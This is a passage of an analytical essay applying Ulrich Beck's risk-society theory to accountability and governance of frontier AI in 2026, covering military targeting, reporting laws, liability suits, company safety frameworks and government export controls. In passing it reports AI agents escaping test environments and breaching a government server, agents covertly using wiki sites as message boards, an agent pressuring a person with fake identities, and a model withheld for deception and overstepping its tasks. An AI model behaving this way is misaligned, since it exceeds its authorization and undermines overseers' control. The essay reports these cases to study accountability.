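President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike on the Iranian school. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late November. Officials involved told Bloomberg that the causes included faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI (summarized in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. A French account of the same investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir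 est à l'origine*, reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the strike on a school in Iran "a really terrible thing to happen" but didn't know what part Claude had played. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Amodei said this use of Claude did not break Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

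All these statements could be true. Maven may have processed old information correctly, a person may have approved the target in good faith, and Anthropic may not see how the military uses its model. The division of duties that Currie and colleagues propose doesn't settle who is answerable either. If software recommends a school as a target because a database still lists the building as something else, the error could count as a technical flaw, misuse or a failure of oversight.

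Anthropic's defence depends on the human check, and the officials' complaint about overreliance on AI suggests that this check was weak. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the targets at once, so each may have received much more time than that, but the pace would have made it tempting to trust the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". Nobody has yet been identified as that person in this case. Amodei and the retired general David Petraeus both say that a human decides, but neither says who it was.

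Minab differs from Altenstadt in that a single military fired the missiles, and under international law the United States is responsible for what its forces do, whatever software they use. Much of the uncertainty about the cause would disappear if the Pentagon published its inquiry, but nothing obliges it to. Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that after grave harm to civilians the United States should have to pause, submit to an independent audit and account for itself in public. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so whatever went wrong at Minab may have gone wrong elsewhere.

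American courts are unlikely to help the families. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system. An appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992 because federal law bars suits against the government over wartime combat, and the court extended this protection to the manufacturers. Four years later the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Neither the government nor the manufacturers were held liable in court, even though it was clear who had fired the missile and who had built the system.

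### Reporting laws

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI that could make companies more accountable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, which will take place every year from 2028.

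California's reporting deadline almost certainly didn't apply to the Medicare breach, because it covers only critical safety incidents. The state's definition covers deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and models that deceive their own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent reading files on a statistics server falls far short of that. If the deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to a health agency in Canberra. The deadline also runs only from when the developer discovers the incident, so it wouldn't have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI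 discovered the breach.

SB 53 has another gap, which became visible only in December 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold legislators chose to cover the most capable ones. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If Kaplan counted operations the way the statute does, Anthropic would not have to report an incident involving one of these models to California, however serious it was.

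The fines are small too. California can demand up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so it took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. The audits in Illinois may matter more, because auditors can find problems that a company hasn't looked for. How much they find will depend on what they are allowed to see and on who decides what counts as an AI risk.

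### The European investigations

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $390 million, based on its 2025 revenue. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month. Both companies have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and into other people's systems.

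The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. The model that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was never on sale. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a government server in daily use certainly counts as real-world conditions. A company could reply that the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intended the agent to reach that server.

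If the exemption holds, a developer will be more answerable for a model it sells with safeguards than for one it trains without them. Giddens suggested in 1998 that firms should think through a product's whole life before releasing it. He had in mind the Brent Spar, an oil installation whose owner had not properly planned its disposal. With frontier AI, the neglected stage may be the period before release, when the model can already do damage.

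### Suing a developer

A fine goes to the state, so victims who want compensation have to sue. This will become easier in Europe from 9 December 2026, when a revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone hurt by a defective product needn't prove that anybody was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This largely fixes the problem of the four factories.

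The directive protects only individuals, and mainly against injury and damage to their property or data, so Services Australia could not have used a law like it. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who blame a company's negligence rather than a defect in the product.

The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so people sue mostly under state law. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed and accepted that the app could count as a product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was responsible. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI replied that Adam had misused ChatGPT and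 broken its terms of use.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, as OpenAI does in the Raine case.

Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard US consumer terms have capped it at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so someone with a $20 monthly subscription could recover at most $240. Anthropic's consumer terms have used the same $100 minimum but count only six months of payments. Courts don't always enforce such caps, especially after a death or injury, and the caps can't bind anyone who never agreed to them, such as the Australian government and the families in Minab.

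The lawsuits support part of Giddens's prediction, since people are suing over chatbots' advice, copied books and much else. But people can sue only over a loss that a court recognizes, and that loss has little to do with how large a risk the company took. Anthropic's large copyright settlement, for example, compensates authors for pirated books. When an agent breaks into a government's computer and happens to find only statistics, its developer apologizes and voluntarily spends some money, even though the next agent to break in might find something worse.

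### Who keeps the records?

One good objection to applying Beck's theory here is that a handful of known companies train the most capable models, and an agent's actions leave a detailed record. The Cumbrian sheep farmers had to trust scientists about where the caesium came from, but OpenAI could tell Services Australia what its agent had done on the server almost three months earlier, including the test file. The UK AI Security Institute could also identify which model had taken each unsanctioned action in its July test. The objection is right for incidents like these. Nobody has to divide the blame among several companies, and if the company responsible escapes punishment, it is because no law penalizes what it did.

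Records help outsiders only if the company reads them and passes on what it finds. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching billions of training and evaluation runs, a search it began only after another of its agents caused trouble in July. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after journalists found a German site that a swarm of the agents had taken over (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

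A case from Canada shows that a record achieves little by itself. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user, and the company banned the account without telling the police. The user later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the deadliest in Canada in nearly four decades. Altman apologized and OpenAI lowered its threshold for contacting the police, but The Next Web (2026) notes that the changes are voluntary and that no Canadian law requires such reports. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had found a second account belonging to the killer only after the killer's name became public. The killer was the main culprit, and a duty to report users would reduce many innocent people's privacy, but OpenAI alone decided how to weigh that privacy against other people's safety.

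Sometimes the developer doesn't have the records. Amodei could not say what Claude had done at Minab, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with the copies they download.

Records won't help establish who is answerable for harms that build up from many small decisions. Suppose thousands of companies each use AI to do the work of a few junior employees. A graduate who can't find a first job as a result would have nobody to sue, because the developers sell a product that works, the employers break no law, and each employer's decision makes hardly any difference to the job market.

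## Who defines what counts as an AI risk?

A graduate who can't find a first job because of AI would struggle to get the loss counted as an AI risk. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and the steps they will take if a model turns out to be dangerous. The frameworks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in 2025 did not track unemployment. Leaving it out was a decision, and Beck thought decisions about what counts as a risk were among the most important in a risk society.

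In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck lists the definition of risks as a source of conflict, alongside their production and distribution. In *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks*, the German sociologist Christoph Lau treats disputes over definition as a new type of social conflict, in which opponents use scientific findings against each other.

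### Beck's four questions

Beck, in *World at Risk* (2008), sets out four groups of questions for finding out who holds the power to define a risk:

1. Who determines how harmful a product is? Does responsibility lie with those who produce the risk, those who benefit from it or those it may hurt?
2. What do people know about the causes, and who decides when to recognize a link between cause and effect? Who has the right to demand information, and from whom?
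3. What counts as proof when all knowledge is contested and a matter of probability?
4. Who decides on compensation, and how far should the people worst affected help to write the rules?

Giddens asks much the same questions and also asks what level of risk is acceptable. Mythen, in *Ulrich Beck* (2004), calls "relations of definition" a notoriously slippery term and takes it to mean mainly the institutions that identify and assess dangers, such as government, science, the law and the mass media. In frontier AI, the companies that make the product do much of this work themselves. They have less control over the fourth question, compensation, which depends largely on courts.

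### Which dangers make the list

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and named three main categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A danger must meet five criteria to be included. The path to harm must be plausible, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability that would cause it. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

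Each test is reasonable, since no company can run experiments on everything, but together they exclude whole kinds of harm. Ordinary fraud doesn't qualify because people could already commit it before 2021. The graduate's lack of a job doesn't qualify because the harm builds up slowly and could still be put right. Measurability is the oddest requirement, because being unable to measure a danger is hardly evidence that it is small. OpenAI does keep a second list for dangers that might be severe but don't yet pass, including models that deliberately underperform on tests.

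OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI disaster that killed 500 people would fall short of that but would easily count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. Giddens says that nobody can describe a risk without referring to a value, and here somebody had to choose the values, a number of casualties and a sum of money.

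Companies also change which risks they track. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe. It dropped persuasion in the 2025 revision, saying it would deal with the problem through other rules, such as its ban on using its models for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The companies' opposite decisions are unlikely to reflect opposite changes in the risk itself.

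Outsiders have written at least one competing list. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four dangers that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted it after consulting about 1,000 participants, including the companies. Meta refused to sign, but OpenAI signed and so had to assess persuasion again, a few months after removing it from its own list.

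### Who runs the tests?

The companies also write most of the thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds but doesn't set them. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so what it counts as safe enough can depend on its competitors' safeguards.

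The burden of proof varies with the danger. In 2025, some developers added safeguards against biological weapons without proof of harm, roughly as the precautionary principle recommends. But Adam Raine's parents, who blame ChatGPT for their son's death, have to persuade a court that it contributed. The difference is partly justified, since a pathogen could kill far more people, but it probably also exists because an AI company sets the standard of proof in the first case and is the defendant in the second.

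Beck's question about who has the right to demand information is the most difficult one for the companies, because most outside evaluators get information only with the companies' permission. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it see some of the model's reasoning and gave it background information about the model. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it, a condition that METR said applied to none of its other reports. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. By contrast, the AI Act gives the European Commission the right to demand access to a model, including its source code. In the United States, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.

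### "Super Intelligence"

Governments can also define a risk by naming it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order does not change the legal definition of AI, so companies' duties stay the same.

The change could still affect how people argue about the danger. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. A federal agency now has to use the same word for the software that sorts its email. Anyone who wants officials to treat the hypothetical kind differently will need a new word for it. People who call for a ban on superintelligence can expect the objection that it would also ban spam filters. It is unclear whether the White House intended this.

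### Stilgoe and the technoscientific elite

Stilgoe (2024), in *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*, argues that people are imagining AI's risks and responsibilities in ways that serve a "technoscientific elite". Organizations in Britain and elsewhere presume to know what worries the public and to address those worries on its behalf. New research communities are forming around AI safety and alignment. Stilgoe thinks these approaches rest on a view of the technology's direction that scholars of science and society should already have discredited.

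Such a view might help the elite. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, it no longer seems worth asking whether to build it, only how to make it safe, and the people who build it look like the natural experts on that. Anthropic uses this reasoning to defend its "calculated bet". The safety frameworks also support Stilgoe's argument, since the public had no part in choosing which risks OpenAI would track.

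But talk of catastrophe doesn't always serve the companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. If an elite had invented the fear for its own benefit, it would presumably have welcomed the bill. Stilgoe's claim explains who gets to speak better than it explains why they are afraid. Stilgoe also admits to promoting "Responsible AI" and taking part in debates about it as well as analyzing them, and so has a stake in the argument too.

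### The Karlsruhe review

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who have ties to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examine how academics argue that AI poses an existential risk. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly literature, and found 233 entries. They removed 45 duplicates, kept 110 of the rest after reading the abstracts, and dropped another 29 on closer reading, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

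Bareis and colleagues are critical of most of what they found. Many papers present AI as humanity's competitor and measure it by its victories in games and tests. A considerable proportion define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. Papers often begin with AI and shift to "artificial general intelligence" without explaining what that is. The American order makes a similar shift. Precise forecasts are very common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another puts the chance of artificial general intelligence within the next few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues say such numbers make the forecasters seem objective and turn them into "experts".

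Hardly any of the papers discuss chips, investment, ownership or politics. In one exception, David Thorstad argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. Another compares uncontrollable AI to an economy of corporations that already manipulate people for profit. The review concludes that existential risks from AI are "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems people would rather have than their real ones, and that policymakers need not prioritize them.

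The complaint about missing social conditions is a good one and bears on Beck's second question. Treating the model as a self-contained agent assumes from the outset that the cause of a catastrophe would lie in the model, and leaves out the company that trained it and the investors who wanted it sooner.

The conclusion is much weaker. Bareis and colleagues rarely say how many papers make a given mistake, so "many" could mean 20 or 60. They admit that their two databases miss part of the field and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Many people who run experiments on AI systems also publish elsewhere, often first in preprints and company reports. And a danger can be plausible even when people argue for it badly. In the UK institute's July 2026 test, an agent used fake identities to pressure a real person, and observing this didn't require settling whether the agent was conscious.

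The review's account of American politics is also doubtful. It claims that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen has compared people who fear existential risk from AI to a cult, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

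### Price's reply

A warning can be true even if companies profit from it. The philosopher Price (2023) makes this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, against an editorial in *Nature*. The editors had dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that it helped technology firms attract investment and weaken the case for regulation. Price replies that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

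Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay the launch. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. The seals would have failed even if the engineers had given their warning to win a promotion. Price says decision makers should disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, except where the motive affects how far to believe them.

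Price also thinks those who want to dismiss an existential risk should bear a heavier burden of proof than those who take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing one could be catastrophic. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

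Price uses commercial aviation to set a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one accident per 10 million flights. For 8 billion people, a chance of one in 10 million is an expected loss of 800 lives. Even LeCun's ceiling on the danger, 0.01%, is 1,000 times higher than Price's limit. But Price doesn't say whether the limit applies to each model, each year or the whole future of AI. If it applied to each model, 1,000 releases would add up to a chance of about one in 10,000.

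One objection is that anyone could block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny, and that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. This brings back Beck's questions, because somebody has to decide who the experts are. Price advises listening to them "insofar as you can tell who they are". He once directed a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, but his argument implies that this is no reason to disbelieve him.

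Price's principle rebuts the argument that a warning must be false because it is useful to somebody. It gives people a reason to take a danger seriously but no guidance on what to do about it, and it does not answer most of Stilgoe's complaint about power. For example, a company may be right that its model could help a terrorist and also be glad of a reason to keep the model away from competitors.

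Price and his opponents also disagree about whether discussing existential risk takes attention from present harms. Price wants researchers to study both together, while Bareis and colleagues point out that public attention is limited. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments on this question with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result is reassuring about the public, but it doesn't show how legislators or funders divide their time and money.

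### Are risks real or defined?

The anthropologist Mary Douglas thought that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to and picks the ones that suit its way of life. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky describe the Lele, a people in what was then Zaire, who suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and much else but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. The Lele blamed these on wrongdoing by powerful people, so fear of these dangers helped keep leaders in check. Douglas and Wildavsky explained American environmentalism in a similar way, arguing that groups with weak internal authority hold their members together by pointing to a vast hidden danger from big organizations outside.

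Douglas's theory can explain almost any fear after the fact, so it is perhaps too easy to use it to sort AI fears by profession, with engineers worrying about technical failures that engineers might fix, security officials about foreign enemies, and sociologists about corporate power. The theory is also little help in judging whether a fear is justified. Lightning does kill people, and Douglas later insisted that she was explaining how dangers become political, not denying that they were real.

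Beck objected that Douglas and Wildavsky missed a change in the dangers themselves, since earlier peoples had no means of destroying all life on earth. Yet he often sounds like Douglas. In his 2009 article, he writes that "there is no ontology of risk" and that risks do not exist independently, as things do. In the same article, he calls modern threats "objectively uncontrollable" and says humanity has gained an unprecedented power to destroy itself. Critics find this position unstable. Mythen, drawing on the sociologists Jeffrey Alexander and Philip Smith, complains that Beck shows how official institutions silence other views of risk, then writes as if he and the environmental movement knew the truth.

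Mythen's example is the Brent Spar oil installation. In 1995 the campaign group Greenpeace estimated that it held about 5,000 tonnes of oil, while its owner, Shell, said about 50. An independent inspection found 75 to 100 tonnes, and Greenpeace apologized. Shell's estimate was much closer even though the company had an interest in a low number, which counts against judging a claim about risk by who makes it.

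Beck's distinction between risk and catastrophe removes some of the difficulty. If risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe, it exists only where people anticipate one, which they do through tests, laws and news reports. The physical danger, such as the caesium on the Cumbrian hills, exists whether or not anyone anticipates it. Beck said elsewhere that he chose between the two approaches pragmatically, depending on his question. This is defensible as long as he says which one he is using, but he often doesn't.

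Critics of AI companies need the realist half. A critic who says that OpenAI's list leaves out a danger has to believe that the danger exists whether or not OpenAI lists it. If risks were only the outcome of a struggle over definitions, whoever won that struggle could not be wrong about what the risks are.

### Scaremongering and cover-up

The debate over AI includes both accusations in Giddens's dilemma, scaremongering and cover-up. *Nature*'s editorial is an example of the first. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, made the second in an open letter. They wrote that the companies held substantial private information about the risks of their systems, had only weak obligations to share it with governments, and had confidentiality agreements that kept employees from speaking out.

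Giddens had governments in mind, and the ministers who handled the BSE crisis were not selling beef themselves. An AI company sells the product it warns about, so the public may suspect it of advertising when it issues a warning and of hiding something when it doesn't.

Giddens hoped that more public involvement in science might soften the dilemma, though he didn't expect it to go away. Outside inspection of AI companies would help more with accusations of a cover-up than with accusations of scaremongering. An inspector with enough access can find a test result that a company has hidden, but can't show that a disaster would have happened without the warning. If nobody ever uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon, people could still argue about whether the safeguards of 2025 prevented an attack or were never needed.

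## Where are decisions about frontier AI made?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. In June the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two of the company's later models. No legislature voted on either decision. Beck would have called the first one subpolitics. He thought companies and laboratories change society more than laws do, and parliaments mostly find out afterwards. The second decision is harder to fit to his theory, because the state stepped in only three days after Anthropic began selling one of the models.

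### Progress in place of a vote

In the last chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck argues that industrial society gives each citizen two roles. People expect a say in the laws they live under as voters, but in business they pursue their own interests and need nobody's consent. Research and investment count as business, so they are treated as non-political however much they alter everyday life. Beck writes that "progress replaces voting," since people accepted this arrangement as long as they believed that technical progress would make everyone better off.

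Beck says parliaments don't vote on whether to introduce microelectronics or genetic technology; at most, they vote on subsidies. Companies plan in secret because of their competitors, so politicians hear of a decision only after a company has committed its money, when any objection threatens jobs. The government then has to defend a change it didn't plan and deal with the side effects. Beck compares politics in this position to a "publicly financed advertising agency" for technology's benefits.

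Beck's extreme case is medicine. Between 1978 and 1982, West Germany registered just over 70 births from in vitro fertilization. By early 1984 there had been more than 500, while expert commissions around the world were still writing their reports on the consequences. He says this is like debating a law after it has taken effect. Doctors could act so freely because a clinic brings research, training and treatment together under the profession's control. He thought engineers rarely have that freedom, because they work to industry's standards.

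A frontier AI company resembles the clinic more than the engineers in Beck's account, since the same organization does the research, builds the model and decides when millions of people can use it. But Beck thought the doctors and scientists who transform society in this way hardly notice they are doing it, whereas Altman and Amodei have written for years about transforming society.

In *The Reinvention of Politics* (first published in German in 1993), Beck counts technology, the environment, the family and gender relations as matters for subpolitics. In a chapter translated into Slovenian as *Izumitev političnega*, he asks whether subpolitics stops short of real power over armies, foreign policy, growth and jobs, and whether it lasts only as long as the state supports it with law and money. *Risk Society* had already granted that the state keeps its monopoly in foreign policy, military policy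 and internal security. Most of the American government's interventions in AI in 2026 were in those areas.

### Politics as a side effect

The sociologists Holzer and Sørensen, in *Politik i det refleksive moderne*, point out that Beck uses "subpolitics" for two different things. Passive subpolitics is the political side effect of ordinary business or science. The scientists who mapped the human genome, for example, weren't trying to set a political agenda, but their work will change the lives of millions. Active subpolitics is deliberate action outside formal politics, such as a campaign group's boycott. The passive kind often provokes the active kind, because people protest when somebody else's decision harms them.

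Holzer and Sørensen are more cautious than Beck about what should follow. They argue that the word "political" stops being useful if it applies to every decision. They also doubt that society should put all company decisions to a democratic process, since that would have its own side effects.

Curran (2017) applies Beck's argument to digital technology in *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy*, arguing that digital companies create *faits accomplis*, changes that are in place before democratic institutions can consider them. Curran's examples are changes in how people spend time together and alone, the threat that AI will increase unemployment and inequality, and the environmental damage from devices that are always on and constantly need upgrading. The argument still holds for AI, which more than a billion people now use although no legislature decided whether to introduce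 it. But a model that is not open-weight is easier to undo than most *faits accomplis*, because its developer can switch it off overnight.

AI companies partly fit both of Holzer and Sørensen's categories, passive and active subpolitics. Their effect on the job market is passive because it is a side effect of selling a useful product. But they also deliberately choose their models' values, refuse some military work and draft legislation. Campaign groups act deliberately too, but they don't own the technology they campaign about.

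### Two models held back

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organizations it selected, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything as capable. No American law required this, and the company judged for itself how dangerous the model was. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic's judgement was reasonable but open to dispute, and outsiders had no formal way to dispute it. A hospital that wasn't on the list could ask to join but had nobody to appeal to if Anthropic refused.

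Anthropic also decided when the public could use a model of this class. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a month before its planned release, according to a Reuters report on the 28th. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

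This counts against the cynical view that companies never follow their own rules against their own interests. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the results and could have changed the standard or its judgment. Elected officials had a small role. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that a committee of OpenAI's board could halt a release. The committee can overrule OpenAI's managers, but people a model might harm have no right to bring a case before it.

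Both decisions were probably good, but Beck's complaint still applies because it concerns who decides. Holding Mythos Preview back meant that a private company chose which organizations could repair their software months before others.

### Who writes a model's values?

Companies also write documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents, which affect more conversations than most laws do, cover what a model should refuse to do, how it should handle political controversy, and whom it should obey when the developer, a business customer and a user want different things.

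Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI write these documents, and the companies can revise them whenever they like, though both have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model, and about half of the resulting ideas overlapped with its own. It trained an experimental model on the public's version. The following year it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and made some changes to the Model Spec. The results weren't binding in either case, and the company decided which suggestions to accept. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, but the company could remove this restriction on itself.

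A dispute with the Pentagon made these private choices public. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. He said the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military behaves. Amodei partly agreed. In remarks quoted in Compact, he said "I think Congress needs to act here", but added that Congress doesn't move fast. He thought that in the meantime Anthropic could judge what its models do reliably and where the technology was getting ahead of the law.

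Hegseth was right that nobody elected Amodei, but a supplier who declines a job isn't governing anyone, and the military could buy from another company. Hegseth's argument is stronger if only one company can do the work. Both men claimed to speak for American values, but no vote in Congress had settled the question.

openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics* describes the frontier companies as "free from democratic oversight" and almost like states in their power. By the middle of June, the comparison with states looked exaggerated.

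### The June order and the export controls

Mythos Preview alarmed the US government, which drafted an executive order on early access to the most capable models. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

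Companies take part voluntarily under the executive order. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be for the order to cover it. One clause states that nothing in its section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

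Ten days later the government found another way to stop a release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Security specialists in allied countries lost access too, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

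The two sides disagreed about the danger, and no judge or independent body decided who was right. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got round Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

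The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce probably relied on a 2018 export control law that lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, by letter and without consulting anyone. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein finds this legal basis plausible on its face but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't. Harvard Law Review also considers the regulations a strained fit. One critic, quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, said export rules are not "a roving license to ban unsafe products". But a lawsuit would have been difficult, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from the usual judicial review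 of federal agencies.

Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June, Commerce let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. Commerce lifted the controls four days later, and the models became available again on 1 July. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

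Beck contrasted slow, divided democratic politics with the clinic, where the same people make the rules and carry them out. In June the Commerce Department worked more like the clinic. It made a rule for one company, enforced it the same evening and decided itself when the company had done enough. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes even the milder order of 2 June as part of a preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rules.

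### A licence in all but name

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without needing a letter. The company said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and Altman called it bad news. The government approved a broad launch in July.

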